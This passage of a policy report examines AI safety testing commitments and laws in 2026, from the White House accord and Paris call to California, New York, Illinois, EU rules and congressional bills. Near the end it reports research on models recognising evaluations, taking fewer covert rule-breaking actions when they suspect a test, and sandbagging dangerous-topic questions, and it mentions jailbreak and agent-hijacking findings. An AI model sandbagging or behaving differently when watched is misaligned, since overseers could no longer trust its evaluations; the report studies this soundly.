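Seven weeks later, the administration was pressing Meta to submit its models for review. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Meta was the only holdout among major American developers. The quotation in a headline published the same day, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026), suggests that an agreement may have been close.

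Meta was invited to a White House meeting on voluntary testing in August, and in September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed an accord that provides for outside auditors. Neither the invitation nor the accord gives CAISI access to an unreleased model. The claim about every major developer was wrong when the press made it in May, and it was still wrong in late June.

Whether Meta was the "only holdout" depends on which companies count as major developers. Amazon and Nvidia had both published safety frameworks, but neither appears in CAISI's May announcement.

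### The June order and the unpublished tests

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order created no licence, so a developer can release a model without the government's approval. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, calls the order a retreat from an earlier draft with a much longer review period.

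The administration then worked on the tests, which were to measure hacking ability. On August 3, soon after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems, the White House said the details were final. It did not say which measures it would use or how it would report the results, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet Trump officials about AI safety testing* (2026). OpenAI asked the administration to put the Commerce Department's specialists at the centre of the testing.

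There may be good reasons to keep some test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on them and an attacker could learn from them. But if the whole framework is secret, insurers, customers and smaller developers can't treat a test as a common standard, because they don't know what it requires. ARY News' *Meta, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI to meet with Trump advisers* (2026) reported that five Democratic senators complained in August about "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" and asked for a law that would make testing permanent.

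The framework reportedly excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. In one respect, testing before release matters most for these models, because a company that later discovers a danger can't recall copies from other people's computers. With a closed model, it could add a filter or withdraw the model. However, small companies and universities release many open models, and a review of up to 30 days could burden them more than it would burden Google.

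### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The White House now lists xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The one-page accord is not legally enforceable, but it allows for its measures to become law later.

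The accord has four layers. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and an internal team checks whether that monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then checks it too, and an independent committee of the company's board receives the reports from both.

An auditor who follows this text might never test a model, because the job is to assess whether the company's own controls work. That can still be valuable, since an auditor may notice that a company skipped a test or ignored its result. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text names no common auditor or single testing method. Each company will choose its own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly for pollution audits in Gujarat.

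On December 3 the administration and the companies agreed on the first deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

- By December 31, 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. Its board committee "will aim to" meet by the same date to review compliance.

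The auditors are due a month before the standards they will presumably check. This may not matter much if they help write the standards, but then they will be partly auditing their own work.

### The Paris call

On November 9, 2026, six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), a Turkish report based on a statement from the Canadian prime minister's office, names them all. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. BetaKit pointed out that Google, Meta and the US and Chinese governments had not signed when the call was announced. Nvidia and xAI were not on the list either.

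The developers promised to disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and build ways to shut the models down. The evaluations should cover cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over AI systems. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public collection. That goes further than the September accord, under which the auditors report to the company's board. But Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French presidency's announcement.

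Only Anthropic and OpenAI have joined all of these arrangements, from the 2023 White House commitments to the Paris call. Microsoft did not sign the accord, and Google had not signed the Paris call.

### The record by developer

The table summarises the public record for eight developers. "All nine" and "six of nine" refer to the elements that METR looked for in December 2025. A company with a blank record may still run tests.

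| Developer | Own testing policy | Published results | Third-party evaluation | Government access before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Framework with all nine elements in 2025, weakened in February 2026 | Detailed reports with major models | Outside testers, with an auditor due by December 31, 2026 | CAISI, since August 2024 |
| OpenAI | Framework with all nine | Detailed reports with most major models | Outside testers, with an auditor due by December 31 | CAISI, since August 2024 |
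| Google DeepMind | Framework with all nine | Detailed reports, at least one of them weeks late | Outside testers, with an auditor due by December 31 | CAISI, since May 2026 |
| xAI | Framework with six of nine | Report on Grok 4 came about six weeks after release | Auditor due by December 31 | CAISI, since May 2026 |
| Meta | Framework with all nine | Little on dangerous capabilities by mid-2025 | Auditor due by December 31 | No agreement as of late June 2026 |
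| Mistral | No framework on METR's list | Little on dangerous capabilities in 2025 | Promised in the Paris call | Not among the partners CAISI announced in May 2026 |
| DeepSeek | No framework on METR's list | Safety results for its R1 model, months after release | CAISI tested its models after release | Chinese review, mainly of content |
| Zhipu | Signed at Seoul, but no framework on METR's list | Little on dangerous capabilities by mid-2025 | Outsiders can test its open models after release | Chinese review, mainly of content |

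The entries for mid-2025 rely on the summer 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The index found that only three of the seven companies it graded, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism and cyberattacks. The other four were Meta, xAI, Zhipu and DeepSeek. These companies may have published more since then, so the entries could understate what they do now.

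Chinese developers are the hardest to judge. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that included red-teaming. Chinese regulators review AI services before public release, but mostly for banned content, so a model can pass and still be good at helping someone write malware. DeepSeek's published results for R1 likewise deal mainly with harmful answers, and less with what the model could do for a skilled attacker.

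Because DeepSeek releases its weights, outsiders can test its models without its permission. In September 2025 CAISI, an American agency, reported that one version of DeepSeek's R1 model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI has a mandate to assess foreign competitors, so the result would be more persuasive if an independent group confirmed it. A test like this also comes too late to influence the release.

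### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic made the best-known promise to act on its test results. Its policy required it to pause training more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. In February 2026 it replaced that policy with one that doesn't require it to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's main reason was that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world could become less safe. It also said that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that one company couldn't meet some of the strictest security requirements without help. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

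The first reason describes a company whose competitive loss, d, is too large for it to act alone, and it would be a sound argument for a law that bound every company. But a company that simply found its promise too burdensome would give the same reason. The change is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment not to develop a model whose risks can't be kept below the threshold, because that commitment made no exception for companies with close competitors.

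Other developers had already made their safeguards conditional on what their rivals did. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote in its framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar exception.

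These clauses have some logic. Like a person who wants dangerous DNA, someone who wants help with a cyberattack will look for the least careful supplier. If one capable model has no safeguards, the safeguards on the others prevent less harm, so h is smaller for each of them. A company that bound itself unconditionally might also abandon its whole policy at the first serious loss of business.

But several companies can reason this way at once. If one developer relaxes its standards because a rival did, a third can cite both as a reason to do the same. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

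Competition may also affect the tests themselves. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Both accounts could be true, and shorter tests aren't necessarily worse, but outsiders can't easily tell whether these were.

Still, testing has spread while competition has intensified. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and there were twelve by the end of 2025. CAISI had agreements with two developers in 2024 and with five by May 2026. Developers have been much more willing to run tests than to bind themselves to act on the results, probably because testing is cheap for a company that spends billions on computing power, whereas delaying a model can lose it customers.

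### Partial adoption and shallow adoption

Adoption of a norm is partial when only some companies follow it, as when five of the eight machine makers run a full test and three run none. Adoption is shallow when companies follow the norm in name but leave out much of what makes it useful. If the other three makers began running the test but spent only ten minutes on it, all eight would have adopted the norm, but the public would be hardly safer than before.

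AI developers follow some of their testing commitments more than others. Of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments, twelve (60%) had published a framework by December 2025, but only seven (35%) had published one that included an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities in testing. All 16 companies that made the White House commitments reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models, but only two showed that their red-teaming covered all the listed risks.

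Late reports are another sign of shallow adoption. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its safety report in August. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short report weeks later, explaining that the first release was experimental. The companies may have finished their tests before release, but customers and outside experts couldn't examine the results when the models came out.

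Partial adoption and shallow adoption need different remedies. Requiring every developer to test would address partial adoption, and would matter most for companies such as Mistral and DeepSeek, if the rule could be applied to them. It would do little about shallow adoption unless it also specified how hard testers must try, which risks they must cover and who checks the work. Legislators who mistake shallow adoption for full adoption could conclude that no law is needed. They could also mistake it for partial adoption and pass a law that companies with shallow testing already satisfy.

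Shallow adoption is also harder to detect. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, but only someone with access to the tests can judge how good they were. The auditors due by the end of December may get that access, though the accord doesn't require them to tell the public what they find. Under the Paris call, outsiders could compare published results in a common format, but only for the companies that signed it.

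## How laws and bills turn AI testing into a duty

A law on AI testing can require a developer to run tests, to publish how it tests, to keep the promises in its own safety framework, to let outsiders check its work, or to wait for official approval before release. These duties differ greatly in strength. If the three holdouts in the opening example only had to publish how they test their machines, they could comply by disclosing that they barely test them.

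By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had passed laws covering frontier developers. The three states mostly require companies to publish their practices and keep their promises, while the EU also requires testing. None of these laws requires a developer to wait for approval.

### California makes companies keep their own promises

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, or intend to, and that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

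Such a company must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The text of the Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including how the company sets its danger thresholds, how it assesses whether a model has reached them, which safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside testers. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The Act doesn't name a test, set a threshold or say how hard testers must try. A company could probably comply by promising a few standard sets of questions in its framework and then running them.

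The Act also covers a narrow range of dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

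A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent of outside involvement by the time it releases a new model. This rule addresses late reports like those on Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. The Act exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model, so a company might try to avoid the rule by calling a release experimental. That claim would be hard to defend if the general public can use the model.

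A large developer that breaks the Act, or its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. The maximum penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million line, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. A developer could easily earn more than $1 million by skipping a test and releasing a month early. Bad publicity from a lawsuit may therefore deter large companies more than the penalty.

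The Act does more to help whistleblowers. Employees who work on these risks can report violations to the attorney general, and employers may not punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to employees who report through it.

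An early dispute showed how hard it can be to enforce a framework that a company wrote itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had classed as highly capable at hacking. The group said OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards for such a model, in case it acted against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. To rule on the accusation, a court would first have had to decide what the framework required.

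Outsiders have little official evidence so far about how well the law works. The state's first summary of safety incidents isn't due until January 1, 2027, and it will give only anonymised totals.

### New York asks for more detail

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, then signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies most of SB 53, including its ten subjects and its thresholds for computing power and revenue.

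New York's Act requires a company's framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, so the attorney general could argue that a vague framework breaks the law. The Act also creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements. If companies publish vague frameworks, the office could try to specify what "in detail" means without waiting for the legislature. California's Act gives no agency a comparable general power.

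From January, a large developer can't operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not its test results. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

For other violations, the amendment cut the maximum penalty to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026) still shows the original penalty of up to $10 million. New York also lacks California's protection for whistleblowers, but it requires companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

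New York has started to test models itself. In November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched a programme at Binghamton University that will involve more than 80 scientists. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the scientists can study only what companies make public, so they will have no access to unreleased models. Their work could still expose a developer whose published results were too favourable.

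### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in May 2026 by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The act follows the same pattern as California's and New York's laws but adds a yearly independent audit, which neither of those states requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its penalties match New York's, and its framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028.

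The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of whether a developer has complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and transparency, which include following the developer's own framework. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls. A competent auditor should notice if a company skipped a test it had promised. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes these as safety audits of frontier models, but the auditor doesn't have to test the model. A company that promised only a ten-minute test could pass by running it.

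The auditor must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did in Gujarat. Illinois guards against lenient audits by requiring the developer to publish the audit report, with redactions, and send a copy to the state within 30 days of receiving it. Other experts can then criticise a careless audit, if the redacted report contains enough detail to judge it.

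The audit rules changed before the bill passed. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments clarified the auditors' qualifications and the protection of companies' secrets after Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others raised concerns. Lawmakers also moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. The delay might help, because few organisations have experience of auditing a frontier developer.

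California may help to supply independent assessors of AI systems. On September 9, 2026, its governor signed SB 813, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lists as a law on independent verification organisations, and a companion bill, AB 1405. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how such organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, while AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. CIO Dive's article mentions no duty on developers to hire one of these bodies. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 also allowed assessments against an "advanced safety standard", which could go further than checking legal compliance.

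SB 813's framework resembles the licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose, but companies aren't required to use them. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls it the first framework of its kind in the nation. That claim is doubtful, because the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had already found similar laws in Virginia and Connecticut. Its comparison, *Toward a Federal Framework*, covers AI laws through June 2026.

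### The European Union requires the tests themselves

Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The companies must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. They have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the rules took effect.

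The duty normally applies to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can add smaller models that it considers equally risky. CSIS cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that three models had passed 10^26 operations by May 2026 and around fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the American laws would cover only OpenAI and xAI. The estimates are probably too low because many developers no longer publish how much computing power they use, which also makes a fixed threshold harder to enforce.

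The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies and other groups. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others have to show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed by August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code went beyond the Act, but it still has to obey Article 55.

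Under the Code, signatories must bring out what a model can really do during testing, the element most often missing from the frameworks that METR examined. They must also use outside evaluators. The Act itself doesn't require this, and companies objected on those grounds. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the working group on technical safeguards, replied that they shouldn't "grade their own homework". CSIS describes exceptions for models similar to one already considered safe enough and for companies that can't find suitable experts. The second exception is necessary while experts are scarce, but it could also excuse a company that didn't look very hard.

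The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation. These powers are much stronger than any American state's, but they are too new to judge by their results.

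### Why the lighter measures passed

CSIS compared nine texts: six bills from five American states, the safety chapter of the EU's Code, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine call for a published safety framework, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. The American bills that became law mostly required what leading companies already did, while more demanding versions failed or lost their strictest parts.

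California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, is the clearest example of a failed bill. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and it would have imposed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out computing power. The newer state bills dropped the shutdown requirement. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then wrote the much less demanding SB 53.

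Outside testing nearly became compulsory in both California and New York. In July 2025, California legislators amended SB 53 to require companies to hire an outside evaluator, but they removed the requirement before the final version. The first version of New York's RAISE Act contained a similar requirement, which legislators also removed after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. Both states now require companies only to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators. New York also dropped a rule that would have stopped developers from releasing models that posed too much risk.

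CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect". Once California had settled on a text that companies would accept, New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards it, though the Massachusetts bill hasn't passed. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers have already made frameworks an industry best practice, but not all of them report consistently or in enough detail. New York's findings use almost the same words.

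This is a fairly pure case of codifying an industry norm. Acemoglu and Jackson's model gives a reason to favour it, since a law close to what companies already do is easier to enforce and can be tightened later. But the political success of these laws is a poor guide to how much harm they prevent, because companies have no reason to fight a rule that changes nothing for them. CSIS itself doubts that the common measures are enough, and cites a review by SaferAI, another organisation that rates developers. The review found that every company with a published framework managed risk weakly or very weakly, with the best scoring 34%. A law that binds companies to such frameworks also makes their weak practices compulsory.

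Stricter measures can sometimes pass. Illinois kept its compulsory audits, and no member of its House voted against them. With so few state bills to compare, it is hard to say whether Illinois is an exception or opinion had shifted by 2026.

### Do binding promises become weaker promises?

If the law penalises a company for breaking its own promises, the company may promise less. Suppose one of the five careful machine makers has published a plan to run ten tests on every design, but occasionally misses three of them. Once missing a promised test is illegal, its lawyers will advise it to promise seven. The public could be worse off even if the company always runs those seven, because it used to run all ten most of the time.

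SB 53 does little to prevent such dilution. A company can weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification doesn't have to be a good one. New York and Illinois have the same rule. OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project could also lead companies to make vaguer promises, because it is easier to show that a company broke a specific one.

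However, a company that worries little about a $1 million penalty has little reason to weaken its safety policy to avoid it. The risk of embarrassment can also discourage a company from weakening its policy, since journalists and employees may notice a weakened policy as readily as a broken one.

The frameworks published so far give mixed evidence. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect, so the law may have played a part. But Anthropic's main reason was competition, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made some of their safeguards depend on rivals' behaviour before California passed the law. Competition was evidently enough to weaken promises even without SB 53.

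Anthropic had also published a separate framework for complying with SB 53 in December 2025, and kept its better-known policy as a voluntary document. So the promise to pause may never have been legally binding. This suggests that companies can also respond to such a law by putting the minimum in the document the state enforces and their ambitions in a voluntary one. That is better than abandoning the ambitions, but the public then has only a voluntary promise on the points that matter most.

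METR's review of twelve frameworks in December 2025 is a useful baseline because SB 53 took effect just afterwards. If, a year later, fewer frameworks from companies under the law contained elements such as conditions for halting development, and other companies' frameworks had not changed, that would be good evidence of dilution. Without that comparison, competition could explain the decline.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report led by Scott Singer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the best case for California's approach. It warns that governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices because they hold much of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence about the results. Public bodies can then check companies' claims, and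 legislators can use the evidence to write better rules. On this view, even a weak framework is useful if it shows legislators where a company's safety practices fall short.

The report says that California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and that SB 53 shouldn't be the state's last word. It also acknowledges that California needs a stronger system of evaluation. This is the main gap in the argument, because the state must take more on trust than it can verify. Officials receive incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments, but the Act gives no agency the power to test a model. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the California agency that receives the incident reports. These moves show how few people are available to check companies without having worked closely with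 them, but they don't discredit the report.

A legislature could limit dilution by setting a minimum, such as requiring developers to test for hacking and biological weapons and to make a serious effort to bring out a model's full capabilities. It could also require approval before a company weakens its framework. None of the three state laws does either, though New York's new office might move towards a minimum through its rules on detail.

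### The bills before Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. Part of it treated frontier developers much as the state laws do, but added independent verification organisations. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act the same month, with Trahan as co-author. This bill is probably a version of that part of the draft, since the two have the same authors and much of the same content.

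Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the FRONTIER Act would require continuing safety assessments, independent audits and incident reports. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Developers would not need permission for every release.

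In September OpenAI backed the bill's audit requirement. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, the company had never before supported a federal mandate for outsiders to assess developers' work. OpenAI may expect to pass such an audit more easily than its rivals, or it may simply prefer one federal rule to many state rules. Either way, its support removes some of the opposition that defeated outside evaluation in California and New York.

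Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan has since been rewriting the bill and that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

The American AI Security Act is the only one of the three main proposals that would delay every covered release. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on November 10. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model before its first release and again after substantial changes. They would also have to provide information about its training, safety tests and planned release. The NSA would look for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or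 radiological weapons. It would have 30 days for this review, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model.

This would deal with shallow testing more directly than an audit of paperwork, because government experts would examine the model themselves. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace those experts. A developer could still release its model if the government missed the deadline, which protects companies from an agency that never answers but also means an understaffed NSA could let dangerous models through. By contrast, President Trump's June order rules out compulsory approval.

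Anthropic has also written a bill and shared a private draft with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says the bill would require developers to test for serious risks and publish safety plans. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review the developers and their models, and would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. Under the policy framework behind the draft, the rules would apply to a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. The state laws could miss a company that invests heavily before it has many customers, but the budget threshold would cover it.

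Under Anthropic's draft, the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the Commerce Department could ask for such an order, and only if the danger came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. A judge would be a useful check on an administration that wanted to punish a company for political reasons. But the procedure could be slow in an emergency, and it would suit a company that wants outside review without giving officials a veto. Because the draft exempts smaller developers, it is less likely than most company-written rules to burden newcomers.

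Other members of Congress want to go further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push a bill requiring companies to be able to shut down their systems. The same idea contributed to the defeat of SB 1047.

The table compares the main laws and proposals.

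| Law or proposal | What it requires on testing | Who is covered | Who checks | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework, follow it, and summarise risk assessments by release | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Attorney general, with help from whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same, with a framework "in detail" | As in California | Attorney general and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
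| Illinois SB 315, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | As in California, plus a yearly audit of compliance | As in California | Independent auditor and attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, signed September 2026 | Rules for outside assessors, with no reported duty on developers to hire one | Verification organisations and auditors | State designation and registry | None reported for developers |
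| EU AI Act, Article 55, enforceable since August 2026 | Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods | Models above 10^25 operations, or chosen by the Commission | European Commission, plus outside evaluators under the Code | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, or withdrawal of the model |
| FRONTIER Act, bill | Continuing safety assessments and independent audits | The largest developers | Independent auditors and the Commerce Department | Emergency order suspending a model |
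| American AI Security Act, bill | Let the NSA evaluate the model before release | "Covered" models | NSA | No release until the developer follows recommendations, unless the government is late |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Test for serious risks and accept outside review | The largest developers, by revenue or research spending | Registered evaluators | Court order halting a model |

### What a federal law could do to the state laws

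The House bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can veto what they pass. In December 2025 he ordered a task force to be set up to challenge state AI laws in court, and his administration has asked Congress to override those laws.

How far a federal law should override state laws is one of the main points in dispute. The Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan's revision would override only those weaker than the federal rule, so states could still set stricter rules. Baker Botts says that Anthropic's draft would displace some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

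To protect its audits, Illinois accepts compliance with a federal scheme in place of its own only if the federal scheme also requires independent audits. This gives federal officials a reason to require audits, but it can't bind Congress. A federal law passed in 2027 could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one is due.

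## The case for and against requiring every developer to test

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, it can leave AI testing voluntary, make it compulsory, or give officials a say over each release. As with boilers and generators, the choice depends first on whether the tests work.

### What tests have caught

Tests have found faults that developers then fixed. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI says that CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the holes within one business day. The UK's AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of those reports led to fixes.

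Test results have also changed how companies release models. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stricter safeguards than its earlier models, because its tests couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. The tests hadn't shown that it would, so a less cautious company with the same results could have released the model without the stricter safeguards.

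This is good evidence that testing improves safeguards, but weaker evidence that it prevents disasters, because nobody knows whether an attacker would have found the same flaws or whether anyone would have tried to build a weapon with Claude Opus 4. The Consumer Product Safety Commission could estimate from records of deaths how many people a safer generator would have saved, but there is no comparable record for AI.

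Testers know least about the danger that a model escapes human control. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there is no accepted way to measure this danger or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors. Testers haven't agreed on methods even for hacking and weapons. Attacking safeguards already turns up faults, so a legislature could reasonably require developers to attack their own long before it could set a pass mark for loss of control.

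### Models that recognise a test

A test is misleading if the model behaves differently than it does in ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models transcripts from tests and from ordinary use and asked which were which. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at this.

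Recognising a test can also change what a model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) examined covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. Models took fewer of them when their written reasoning mentioned that the situation might be a test, and further experiments indicated that this awareness was part of the cause. A model could therefore look more obedient in a test than it would be in ordinary use.

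Capability tests suffer less from this problem, because a model performing at its full ability shows what it can do whether or not it recognises the test. But a model may perform below its ability. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly only on questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did so while scoring roughly as usual on other questions. A developer that wanted to pass a compulsory test could train a model to do the same.

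Volkswagen cheated in this way. In 2015 American regulators announced that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on real journeys, and the European Union has since required road tests as well as laboratory tests.

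The equivalent for AI is to keep examining a model after release, when it is doing real work. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), includes this among its minimum conditions for a federal law. A model's ability to recognize tests is a strong reason not to treat a pass as proof of safety, but a weaker reason not to test. A failed test is still informative, and a model that can recognize a test of its honesty may still fail to hide a weakness in its safeguards.

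### When testing causes the harm

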